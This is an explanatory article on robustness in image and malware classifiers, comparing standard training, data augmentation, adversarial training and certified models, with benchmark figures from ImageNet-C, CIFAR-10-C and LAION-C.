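# Levels of robustness in AI models, from standard training to adversarial training and certified guarantees

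## What robustness means and how its levels are told apart

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs change. The changes may be accidental, like rain on a camera lens, or deliberate, like the edits a malware author makes to get a file past a scanner. Developers can ignore both kinds, train a model on altered data, train it against deliberate attacks, or build it so that they can prove that small changes will not alter its answers. These four levels differ in how much accuracy is lost and how much data and computing is required, and even more in the grounds they give a developer for calling the model robust.

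Most robustness research deals with classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. A classifier might sort photographs into cats, ships and trucks, or emails into spam and ordinary mail. To a computer, a photograph is a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. A neural network turns those numbers into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's parameters, often millions of adjustable numbers, and training is the search for good values for them.

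In standard training, developers look for the parameters that make the average error small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as minimising

E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct class and θ the network's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the data. The formula has no term for inputs that are close to x but not in the data. A network can therefore reach a very low average loss and still misclassify images that are almost identical to ones it classifies correctly, as ordinary networks do.

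### The first adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces such attacks to work from 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. It credits two groups in 2013 with independently finding an effective way to generate adversarial examples against neural networks as well.

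One group came from computer security. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), whose findings date from 2013, describes attacks on programs that detect malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing content from a PDF tends to corrupt it. At each step, the attack used the gradient to find the change that lowered the detector's "malicious" score fastest. A linear detector, which adds up weighted keyword counts, missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. An attacker who could not look inside the detector did nearly as well by training a copy of it on 100 files.

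The neural networks in the same experiment seemed much more robust because the attack was weak. Their score was almost flat far from the boundary between the two classes, so the attacker could not tell from the gradient which way to change a file. When Biggio and colleagues added a term to the attack that made each file look more like legitimate ones, it succeeded far more often.

The other group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), studied images and coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign a picture to a class of their choosing. For every network and every sample they studied, they found a change that people could hardly see. They also compared such changes with random noise on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. For one small network,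 adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training pictures to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused a 5% error rate.

### Threat models, norms and budgets

Whether a model is robust depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one, such as "harmless" for a malicious file. A white-box attacker knows the model and all its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and see the results. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not rely on keeping its design secret. A model that withstands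 white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

Defining an attacker's capabilities requires a measure of how large a change is, and for images researchers mostly use a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the threat model allows under the chosen norm. The most common setting for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, which lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

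Budgets in different norms are hard to compare by eye. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is a change of about 443/255 in ℓ2, whereas ℓ2 experiments often use budgets of 36/255 or 108/255. A developer's claim of robustness "at 36/255" therefore means little unless the developer also specifies the norm.

Carlini and colleagues also insist on a threat model because nobody can refute a claim of robustness without one. A threat model protects the defender too. If a developer claims that a model withstands ℓ2 changes up to 1.5, someone who breaks it with a larger change has learnt something useful but has not disproved the claim. They concede that real attackers rarely keep to a norm, but argue that a model that fails under small, norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones. This argument gives much stronger support for concluding that a model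 is not robust than for concluding that it is.

### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right both unaltered and under every change within the budget. A model f is robust at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the budget.

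Nobody can check that condition by trying every possible change to an image. Even if the attacker can change pixel values only in steps of 1/255, a budget of 8/255 allows 17 values for each of the image's 3,072 numbers, and the number of possible images has 3,780 digits. Researchers therefore look for upper and lower bounds on true robust accuracy.

Attacks give an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. Attacked accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still gets right after a given set of attacks. Because an attack can miss an adversarial example, this figure can be higher than the true robust accuracy but never lower. Stronger attacks cause more errors and so bring the figure closer to the true value, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains.

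From below, researchers use proof. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right and for which a mathematical procedure has proved the answer stable within the budget. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, set out why this figure errs in the safe direction. Practical procedures compute an upper bound on how far any allowed change could lift a wrong class above the right one. If even that bound stays below zero, no adversarial example exists. If it does not, the input may be vulnerable or the bound may just be loose. The procedure can overlook a robust input, but it cannot pass a vulnerable one. Hence:

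certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, measured both certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Their network's design limits how strongly it can amplify a change in its input (a Lipschitz bound). On CIFAR-10 its clean accuracy was 81.1%. With an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, its certified accuracy was 69.9% and its attacked accuracy 76.1%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. At 108/255 they were 40.4% and 62.6%, and the gap had grown from 6 points to 22. The gap nearly vanishes for networks that other researchers trained for provable bounds in ℓ∞. One of these reached 35.3% certified and 35.4% attacked accuracy at 8/255, though its clean accuracy was only 48.9%.

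A wide gap between the share of inputs certified as robust and the upper bound found by attacks may come from the proof procedure rather than the model. Maleki and Adibi tested an MNIST network that attacks had shown to be robust on at most 48% of inputs. One fairly precise procedure certified 22% of the inputs, and combining it with a cruder, faster one raised the share to 36% on the same network.

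Maleki and Adibi call their lower bound "empirical robust accuracy", but Lai and colleagues use that phrase for the result of attacks, so readers have to check which one a paper is reporting. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong nearby. Certified accuracy therefore counts an input only if the answer is both certified and correct. An input's certified radius is the distance from it within which the proof holds.

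### Four levels of evidence

Each of the four levels pairs a way of training with the strongest claim that it normally supports.

| Level | What developers do in training | What they may then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Minimise the average error on unaltered data | Clean accuracy on inputs like the training data |
| Training on altered data | Add noise, blur, cropping and the like, chosen without regard to the model's weaknesses | Average accuracy under the kinds of change in the test |
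| Adversarial training | Compute adversarial examples afresh against the current model and train on them | Attacked accuracy: the known attacks fail on this share of inputs |
| Certified models | Build or train the model so that a proof procedure works well on it | Certified accuracy: no change within the budget succeeds on this share |

The mathematics of training follows the same order. Training on altered data, also called data augmentation, still minimises an average, only over a wider set of inputs. Adversarial training replaces the average with a worst case. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

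min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ is any change the threat model allows. The inner "max" is the attacker's problem and the outer "min" is the developer's. Developers cannot solve the inner problem exactly, so they use the worst change that an attack happens to find. As Brau and colleagues note, they are then minimising a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and the real worst case may be higher. Certified training works with an upper bound in its place. If the upper bound is small, the true worst case is small too.

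The table orders the levels by strength of evidence, so a model at a higher level does not necessarily score better. Brau and colleagues stress that being robust and being provably robust are logically independent. Heavy data augmentation may produce a model that is hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, but its certified radii may be tiny. ISO, the international standards organisation, similarly distinguishes between statistical, formal and empirical assessment methods.

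### Scales that grade breadth

*AI Maintenance* (Chen and Das, 2023), by two researchers at IBM, uses the word "levels" differently. It proposes six levels of AI robustness, modeled on the six levels of driving automation. Level 0 is "no robustness (standard training)". At level 1, a model copes with natural shifts in the data, such as traffic signs against an unfamiliar sky. Level 2 requires robustness to the worst case of a single risk, such as adversarial examples, and level 3 extends this to several selected risks at once. Level 4 requires robustness to all known risks. At level 5, robustness follows human values and user feedback, and the system adds new kinds of robustness by itself.

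Chen (2021) had presented a shorter version two years before in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of AI Models*, a talk at a NIST workshop. It had four levels: distribution shifts, a single threat model, multiple threat models and global robustness. He matched each level with a kind of test, from ready-made test sets at level 1 to white-box attacks at levels 2 and 3. He also separated the evaluations by who carries them out, since a developer can look inside the model and an end user usually cannot.

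Chen and Das say that a higher level on their scale means broader coverage of risks. The required quality of evidence changes only between levels 1 and 2. They write that a fixed test set may be enough for level 1, but that from level 2 upwards evaluators must actively search for failures. The scale does not distinguish further between a model that survived some attacks and a model with a proof of robustness, so both are at level 2 if they deal with one risk.

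A model can rank high on one scale and low on the other. Lai and colleagues certified a larger version of their network on 70.6% of CIFAR-10 test pictures for ℓ2 changes of 36/255. This proof is the strongest kind of evidence, but it covers only one narrow risk. When they attacked the same network with ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 21.0%. A developer can aim for level 3 without proving anything, by testing a model against three types of attack, plus image corruption and misleading backgrounds.

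Both questions matter to a buyer or a regulator, and combining them into a single number would hide the answer to each. The top level is harder to define on the breadth scale, because "all known risks" changes whenever someone publishes a new attack, while a certificate for a stated norm and budget remains valid.

### Why a noise test reveals little about attacks

A linear classifier is simple enough to show the difference between the levels of evidence with a pocket calculator. Suppose it takes the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "ship" and a negative total means "truck". Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a certain picture of a ship gets a score of 0.5. (Ignore the fact that pixel values cannot leave their permitted range.)

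Suppose random noise moves each number up or down by 8/255, about 0.0314, independently and with equal chance. Each move shifts the score by 0.01 × 0.0314 = 0.000314, and most of the shifts cancel. The total shift has a standard deviation of 0.000314 × √3,072, or about 0.017. Changing the classification from ship to truck would take a shift of 0.5, almost 29 standard deviations. A standard inequality for sums of random terms puts the chance of that below 1 in 10^179, so no feasible test with random noise would find a failure.

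An attacker can instead choose the direction of each change, lowering a number by 8/255 where its weight is positive and raising it by 8/255 where its weight is negative. The changes no longer cancel, so the score falls by 0.000314 × 3,072, or about 0.96, to −0.46, which means "truck". Each number has moved as far as it did under the noise, and only the directions of the changes are different.

An ℓ∞ perturbation with budget ε can lower the score by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 30.72 × ε. The answer cannot change as long as this is less than 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5 / 30.72 ≈ 0.0163, or about 4.15/255. The picture is therefore provably safe at 4/255, while an attack exists at 5/255. For a linear model, the lower bound on robustness from certification and the upper bound from attacks coincide. Deep networks have no such simple formula, which is why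 their certified accuracy is lower than their accuracy under attack.

The attack's strength comes mostly from the number of inputs, because many changes too small to notice add up to one large change in the score. With n inputs, the effect of noise grows like √n and the effect of the attack grows like n, so the attack is √n times as strong, or 55 times for a CIFAR-10 picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to counter the belief that adversarial examples came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. They tested it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. The worst-case change with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%.

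Deep networks are not linear, but *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves a result that also holds for nonlinear classifiers, provided the boundary between classes is not too sharply curved. To flip the classifier's answer, a change in a random direction must, with high probability, be about √d times as long in ℓ2 as the shortest change that flips it, where d is the number of inputs. The paper's estimates closely matched measurements on deep networks. If an attacker can search for the worst change within a random 1% of the available dimensions, the change needs to be only about ten times as long as the shortest one.

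Random testing also has a more general weakness, because it can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random cases. An evaluator who tries a million cases has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. That may be good enough for accidental noise, since such a rare fault will seldom do harm, but an attacker searches for failures deliberately instead of drawing cases at random.

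The same reasoning applies to training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack, and another on adversarial examples. Without any such training, this kind of network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples. The noise-trained networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, so the noise made practically no difference, even against a mild, single-step attack. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Because the attack is mild, that network's true error rate is at least 17.9% and could be higher.

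## Fixed test sets: standard training and training on altered data

A fixed test set is a collection of inputs that researchers prepare before running any model on it. Examples include benchmarks of clean accuracy and the collections of blurred, noisy and snowy pictures that provide most of the evidence about standard training and training on altered data.

A network's accuracy depends heavily on the test. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined a WideResNet-28-10, a common network design, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.78% on clean images and 0% under AutoAttack with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested another network of the same design on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with common kinds of damage.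 It classified 96.3% of the clean images correctly and 77.3% of the damaged ones. Changes in brightness lowered its accuracy only to 94.9%, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, lowered it to 54.3%.

Strictly speaking, standard training usually involves altered data too. Yin and colleagues, like most developers, trained all their networks on randomly flipped and cropped pictures. In practice, the two levels differ in how far the alterations go.

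### How ImageNet-C is built and scored

The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took ImageNet's validation pictures and damaged them with 15 algorithms in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
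- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each algorithm runs at five strengths, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. Some of the corruptions are partly random, so the fog, for example, differs from picture to picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on these corruptions, and supply four others, such as speckle noise and mud spatter, for tuning a method before the test.

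They define corruption robustness as the expected accuracy over a set of corruptions C, which should roughly match what cameras meet in the real world:

E over c in C of [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

This score is an average over the kinds of damage that the test's designers foresaw. The worst image that fog or noise could produce barely affects the score, even if the test set includes it.

Hendrycks and Dietterich score a model on each type of corruption by adding up its error rates at five strengths and dividing by the same sum for AlexNet, an image network from 2012. Suppose a model misclassifies 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of the pictures as fog thickens, and AlexNet misclassifies 60%, 68%, 76%, 84% and 92%. The sums are 300 and 380, so the model's corruption error for fog is 300/380, or 79%. The mean corruption error (mCE) averages this ratio over 15 types of corruption. Dividing by AlexNet's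 errors keeps the hard corruptions from dominating the average. A lower mCE is better, and AlexNet's is 100% by definition.

A model can get a good mCE simply by making fewer mistakes on all images, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a relative version, which subtracts the clean error from the error at each severity. If the imaginary model has a clean error of 24% and AlexNet one of 44%, the sums become 300 − 120 = 180 and 380 − 220 = 160, and the ratio is 112.5%. The model still makes fewer errors in fog than AlexNet, but fog increases its error rate more.

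Real networks had the same problem. ResNet-50, the usual baseline in this research, has a clean error of 23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. Its mCE is 76.7%, but its relative mCE is 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that years of better designs had barely changed corruption robustness itself.

*Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) describes two later measures that separate these effects. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on altered data minus the accuracy that a trend line through many models predicts from its clean accuracy. Relative robustness is the change in a model's accuracy on altered data when a developer applies a remedy to it.

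Scores on a fixed test can also depend on details that have little to do with fog or snow. The public ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested one network on the strongest Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 57% when they computed the noise directly but 10% on the published files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions. The plain ResNet-50 baseline has an mCE of 76.7% in Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper but 80.6% in a later one, so it is safest to compare methods only within a single study.

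### Larger models, web-scale data and LAION-C

Larger networks did better on ImageNet-C from the start. When Hendrycks and Dietterich compared ResNeXt-50 with the larger ResNeXt-101, clean error fell by only 1.9 points, from 22.9% to 21.0%, while mCE fell from 68.2% to 62.2%. Relative mCE also fell, from 88.6% to 80.1%, so the larger network lost less accuracy when images were corrupted.

More data has had a larger effect, although it is harder to interpret. Developers now train many vision models on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models lose little accuracy on ImageNet-C even as the corruptions get stronger. On a simplified version with 16 classes, the tested models' scores had levelled off near the top. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 probably do at least as well. ImageNet-C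 is therefore of little use for comparing the robustness of leading models.

A good score on ImageNet-C may not be much evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar kinds of damage either, because the model may have seen the same kinds in training. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a web collection that developers use for training, and easily found pictures with the same noise, blur, weather and compression artefacts as ImageNet-C. A model trained on such a collection has in effect trained on altered data, although nobody altered it on purpose.

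LAION-C is their attempt to tell the two apart. It has six artificial distortions that hardly ever occur on the web:

- a mosaic of small pictures whose colours match the original
- horizontal "glitches" that shift strips of the picture and its colour channels
- a redrawing in short vertical lines
- overlapping geometric shapes
- small patches of other pictures scattered on top like stickers
- a checkerboard of light and dark squares

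Each distortion comes at five strengths, and the task is to sort the pictures into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat or chair. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on the set, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of it. They also showed distorted pictures to 19 people in a darkened booth, for 2.5 seconds per picture.

| Model or observer | Clean ImageNet accuracy (1,000 classes) | LAION-C accuracy (16 classes) |
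|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet only | 81.2% | 19.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B, trained on web data first | 87.6% | 42.3% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL, trained on web data first | 88.6% | 54.8% |
| EVA-G, the best model in the test | 89.8% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o | – | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 50.2% |
| Average human | – | 47.0% |
| Best human | – | 55.2% |

The two ConvNeXt models differ by one point on clean pictures and by 12.5 points on LAION-C, which again suggests that size helps. Since the models were probably not trained on these distortions, the results are also decent evidence that web-scale training brings some robustness to unfamiliar distortions.

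The best models beat people even when stickers or shapes cover most of the object. It is less clear how they do this, but Li and colleagues suspect that they identify the class from small areas of background. A model that recognises a boat by the water around it may do well on this test but badly on a boat in a car park.

Li and colleagues also trained one model on the LAION-C distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on the vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on the mosaics. They did this to show that the distorted pictures still contain enough information to classify, and they ask others not to train on the set. Once a fixed test's contents are in a model's training data, the test no longer measures that model's robustness to new damage.

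### Training on noise

The simplest deliberate alteration is Gaussian noise. During training, the developer adds an independent random number to every pixel value, clips the results to the permitted range, and keeps the original label. The standard deviation of these random numbers, σ, sets the strength of the noise.

Earlier attempts had found that adding Gaussian noise to training images helped against noise and little else. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got better results by tuning the strength of the noise. They started from a trained ResNet-50 and left half of each training batch clean. The best strength was σ = 0.5 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is very heavy noise. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%. Part of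 this gain is unsurprising, because ImageNet-C itself contains Gaussian noise. Without the three noise corruptions, accuracy rose by only 4.8 points, from 42.3% to 47.1%.

The drop in clean accuracy depends on the training recipe. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network from scratch with noise on every picture, at strengths up to σ = 0.4, and its clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.2%. When Yin and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 2.6 points, even though they used much weaker noise, up to σ = 0.1.

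Training on noise does not make a network immune to noise either. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise at σ = 0.15 until it correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training pictures, but it correctly classified only 77.5% of new pictures with the same noise.

Rusak and colleagues then replaced the fixed noise with noise from a second network, the generator. The generator is trained to produce the kind of noise that raises the classifier's loss most, in alternation with training the classifier on that noise. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets the generator's current noise, and 20% gets noise from its earlier versions so that the classifier stays robust to earlier noise. The generator controls only the distribution the noise is drawn from, and cannot tailor the noise to a particular picture as an attacker would. The method therefore lies between training on altered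 data and adversarial training.

With this learned noise, accuracy was 51.1% on ImageNet-C and 76.0% on clean images. The ImageNet-C accuracy is less than two points higher than with well-tuned Gaussian noise.

### AugMix and other mixtures

A developer can also vary the alterations so widely that the network has no single kind of damage to memorise. That is the idea of AugMix, a method by Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*. It alters a training picture in four steps:

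1. Build three chains, each of one to three operations picked at random from a list that includes rotating the picture, shifting it and reducing its number of colour levels.
2. Run the original picture through each chain separately.
3. Blend the three results into one picture, with random weights that add up to 1.
4. Blend that picture with the original, again with a random weight.

The blending keeps the picture recognisable. Without it, a long chain of operations can distort a picture of a bird until it no longer looks like one, and the network would then learn from a wrong label.

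AugMix makes two such versions of every picture and adds a second term to the loss, which penalises the network for judging the three pictures differently. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the class probabilities that the network gives for the original and the two altered versions, and let M be their average. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

JS = ⅓ [ KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) ]

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If there are only two classes and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for all three pictures, the penalty is zero. If it gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, then M is 0.7 and the penalty is about 0.19. The network can lower it only by giving more similar answers.

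Hendrycks and colleagues left out every operation that they thought overlapped with ImageNet-C, such as changes to contrast and brightness. On CIFAR-10-C, the average error of four network designs fell from 29.0% to 12.5%, and their clean error fell from 5.4% to 5.1%. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50's mCE fell from 80.6% to 68.4%, and its clean error fell from 23.9% to 22.4%. Robustness and clean accuracy both improved, but each training step has to process three pictures instead of one.

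They also tested the method's components separately, using a WideResNet on CIFAR-10-C. Error was 26.9% with standard training and 17.0% with random chains alone. Adding the consistency penalty to the chains reduced it to 14.7%, adding blending instead reduced it to 13.1%, and adding both reduced it to 11.2%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the variety that the random chains introduced.

Two other methods belong in the comparison. AutoAugment searches automatically for the mixture of operations that gives the best clean accuracy. Although nobody designed it for robustness, Yin and colleagues found that it raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77.3% to 86.1%, and clean accuracy from 96.3% to 96.9%. Stylised training repaints each picture in the manner of some artwork, so that the network cannot rely on surface texture and has to attend to shape. Rusak and colleagues compared several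 methods on the same network, a ResNet-50:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Stylised pictures | 74.6% | 45.2% | 46.6% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Learned noise | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Learned noise with local patterns, plus stylised pictures | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |

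Noise training looks better than AugMix in the third column and worse in the fourth, where having trained on noise is no longer an advantage. Even the fourth column may overstate the robustness of some methods. Rusak and colleagues point out that reducing a picture's colour levels, one of AugMix's operations, looks rather like JPEG damage. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, which found that such methods worked because their alterations resembled those in ImageNet-C. If that is right, the gains in the table come partly from training on damage similar to the test's, and a buyer whose cameras produce other kinds of damage should expect smaller gains.

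### Gains on noise, losses in fog

An average can also hide large losses. Training with noise raised the accuracy of Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 54.3% to 83.1% on impulse noise and from 56.8% to 80.5% on frosted glass, but lowered it from 90.0% to 71.9% in fog and from 82.3% to 57.0% under changed contrast. Ford and colleagues saw a similar network drop from 85.7% to 19.4% at the strongest contrast setting. A driver-assistance system trained this way might do better at night, when camera noise is high, but much worse in mist.

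Whether such a network counts as more robust depends on the metric. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 77.3% to 82.9%, but its mCE, which Yin and colleagues computed relative to the standard network, improved only from 100% to 98%. Errors in fog had been rare and nearly tripled, and mCE gives such an increase far more weight than average accuracy does because it uses the ratio of the two networks' errors.

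Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by spatial frequency. High frequencies are fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next, and low frequencies are broad areas of light and colour. Random noise is richer in high frequencies than natural pictures are, so a network trained on noise learns to ignore fine detail and rely on broad areas. Fog and contrast changes alter those areas. To test this explanation, the researchers added noise of a fixed size to the pictures and varied its frequency. The standard network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one when the noise was confined to the lowest frequencies, but the noise-trained network did far better at high frequencies.

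Yin and colleagues tried to improve a network's accuracy in fog by training it on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They tentatively suggest that natural images carry most of their information in the low frequencies, so a network cannot learn to ignore those as it can fine detail. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) notes that fine detail is also useful, since removing it considerably lowers accuracy on clean images.

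Training on varied alterations worked better than matching the alterations to the test corruption. AutoAugment without its contrast and brightness operations reached 94.6% accuracy on fog and 95.3% on changed contrast, and did worse than standard training only on pixelation. Yin and colleagues also left out one corruption at a time, training networks on the rest and testing them on the missing one. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 85.0% on frosted glass, but by less than one percentage point on fog.

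Adversarial training has similar side effects. Yin and colleagues found that it raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to 81.0% but lowered accuracy in fog by 17 points, so robustness to attacks does not guarantee robustness to weather. On ImageNet-C, Rusak and colleagues found that it lowered a ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 39.2% to 29.1%.

### Does robustness to noise carry over to attacks?

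Ford and colleagues argue that errors in noise and adversarial examples are two signs of one fault. Take a correctly classified picture and add Gaussian noise of strength σ many times. With n pixel values, nearly all the noisy copies lie at an ℓ2 distance of about σ√n from the original, as if on the surface of a sphere around it. Suppose the classifier is linear, so that a flat plane separates right answers from wrong ones. The error rate μ is then the share of the sphere that the plane cuts off. In high dimensions almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so a plane that cuts off even 1% must pass very near the centre, which is the original picture. The exact distance from the picture to the nearest error is

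d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the noisy copies are 5.54 away. An occasional failure in heavy noise thus implies an adversarial example at less than a twentieth of the distance.

Deep networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula held for them. For each test image, they found the noise strength that caused 1% errors, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the formula's prediction, for both standard and noise-trained networks. In one ImageNet example, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda as a poodle. The formula predicted a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. When the attack was allowed to produce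 any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024.

Ford and colleagues also give a result that assumes nothing about the shape of the network's decision boundary. By a theorem about Gaussian distributions, if a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem applies only to the noisy copies. To conclude that the clean picture is also close to an error, one must assume that the boundary is roughly flat, which they observed but did not prove.

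If the argument is right, making a model more robust to noise should help against attacks, but the formula shows that the benefit grows slowly. Doubling the distance in the CIFAR-10 example from 0.23 to 0.47 would require cutting the error rate in noise from 1 in 100 to about 1.7 in a million. A fixed test of 10,000 pictures is too small to measure such a rate. So although errors on a noise test are good evidence that adversarial examples exist, finding none is poor evidence that the model is free of them.

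Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, qualify the idea that ordinary and adversarial errors share a common fault. They built an artificial visual task with a known boundary between the classes and almost unlimited training data. Ordinary test errors clustered near that boundary, on pictures that people also found hard. Adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Restricting the attacker to inputs that belonged to the task cut adversarial errors by 90%, and training with Gaussian noise removed about as many.

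Noise training has achieved much less on photographs. Rusak and colleagues attacked their ResNet-50 networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. Accuracy under attack was 18.1% with standard training, 28.1% with Gaussian noise and 28.6% with learned noise. An adversarially trained network reached 58.5%, although its clean accuracy was only 60.5%. Researchers usually test ImageNet models at 4/255, which is about 16 times as large. Since the larger budget includes every change that the smaller one allows, the noise-trained networks can only be less robust there. Similarly, Goodfellow and colleagues had found that noise made practically no difference to their digit networks.

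Salvatore and colleagues note that even CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on a web-scale set of images and captions, is vulnerable to adversarial examples, though it performs well on corrupted images.

A noise test can help an evaluator judge a claim that a model resists attacks. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences for ImageNet, such as compressing or randomly resizing the input, which other researchers had already broken. The defences had only made errors harder for attacks to find, without removing them. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a quick test could have raised suspicion before anyone designed a better attack. The test can also mislead. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network withstands small ℓ∞ changes, yet in Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, against 96.9% for an ordinary network.

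## Attack experiments: adversarial training

Random noise prepares a network poorly for attacks because it hardly ever pushes an image in the direction that raises the network's loss most. In adversarial training, the developer uses an attack to look for that direction. The attack changes each batch of training images within the budget to raise the current network's loss, and the developer then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed images. Researchers measure the finished network's robustness by attacking it again, usually with a stronger attack than in training.

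### The min-max objective

For an ℓ∞ budget, the min-max objective from the background section becomes

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Mądry and colleagues trace formulas of this kind to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published on the subject from 1939.

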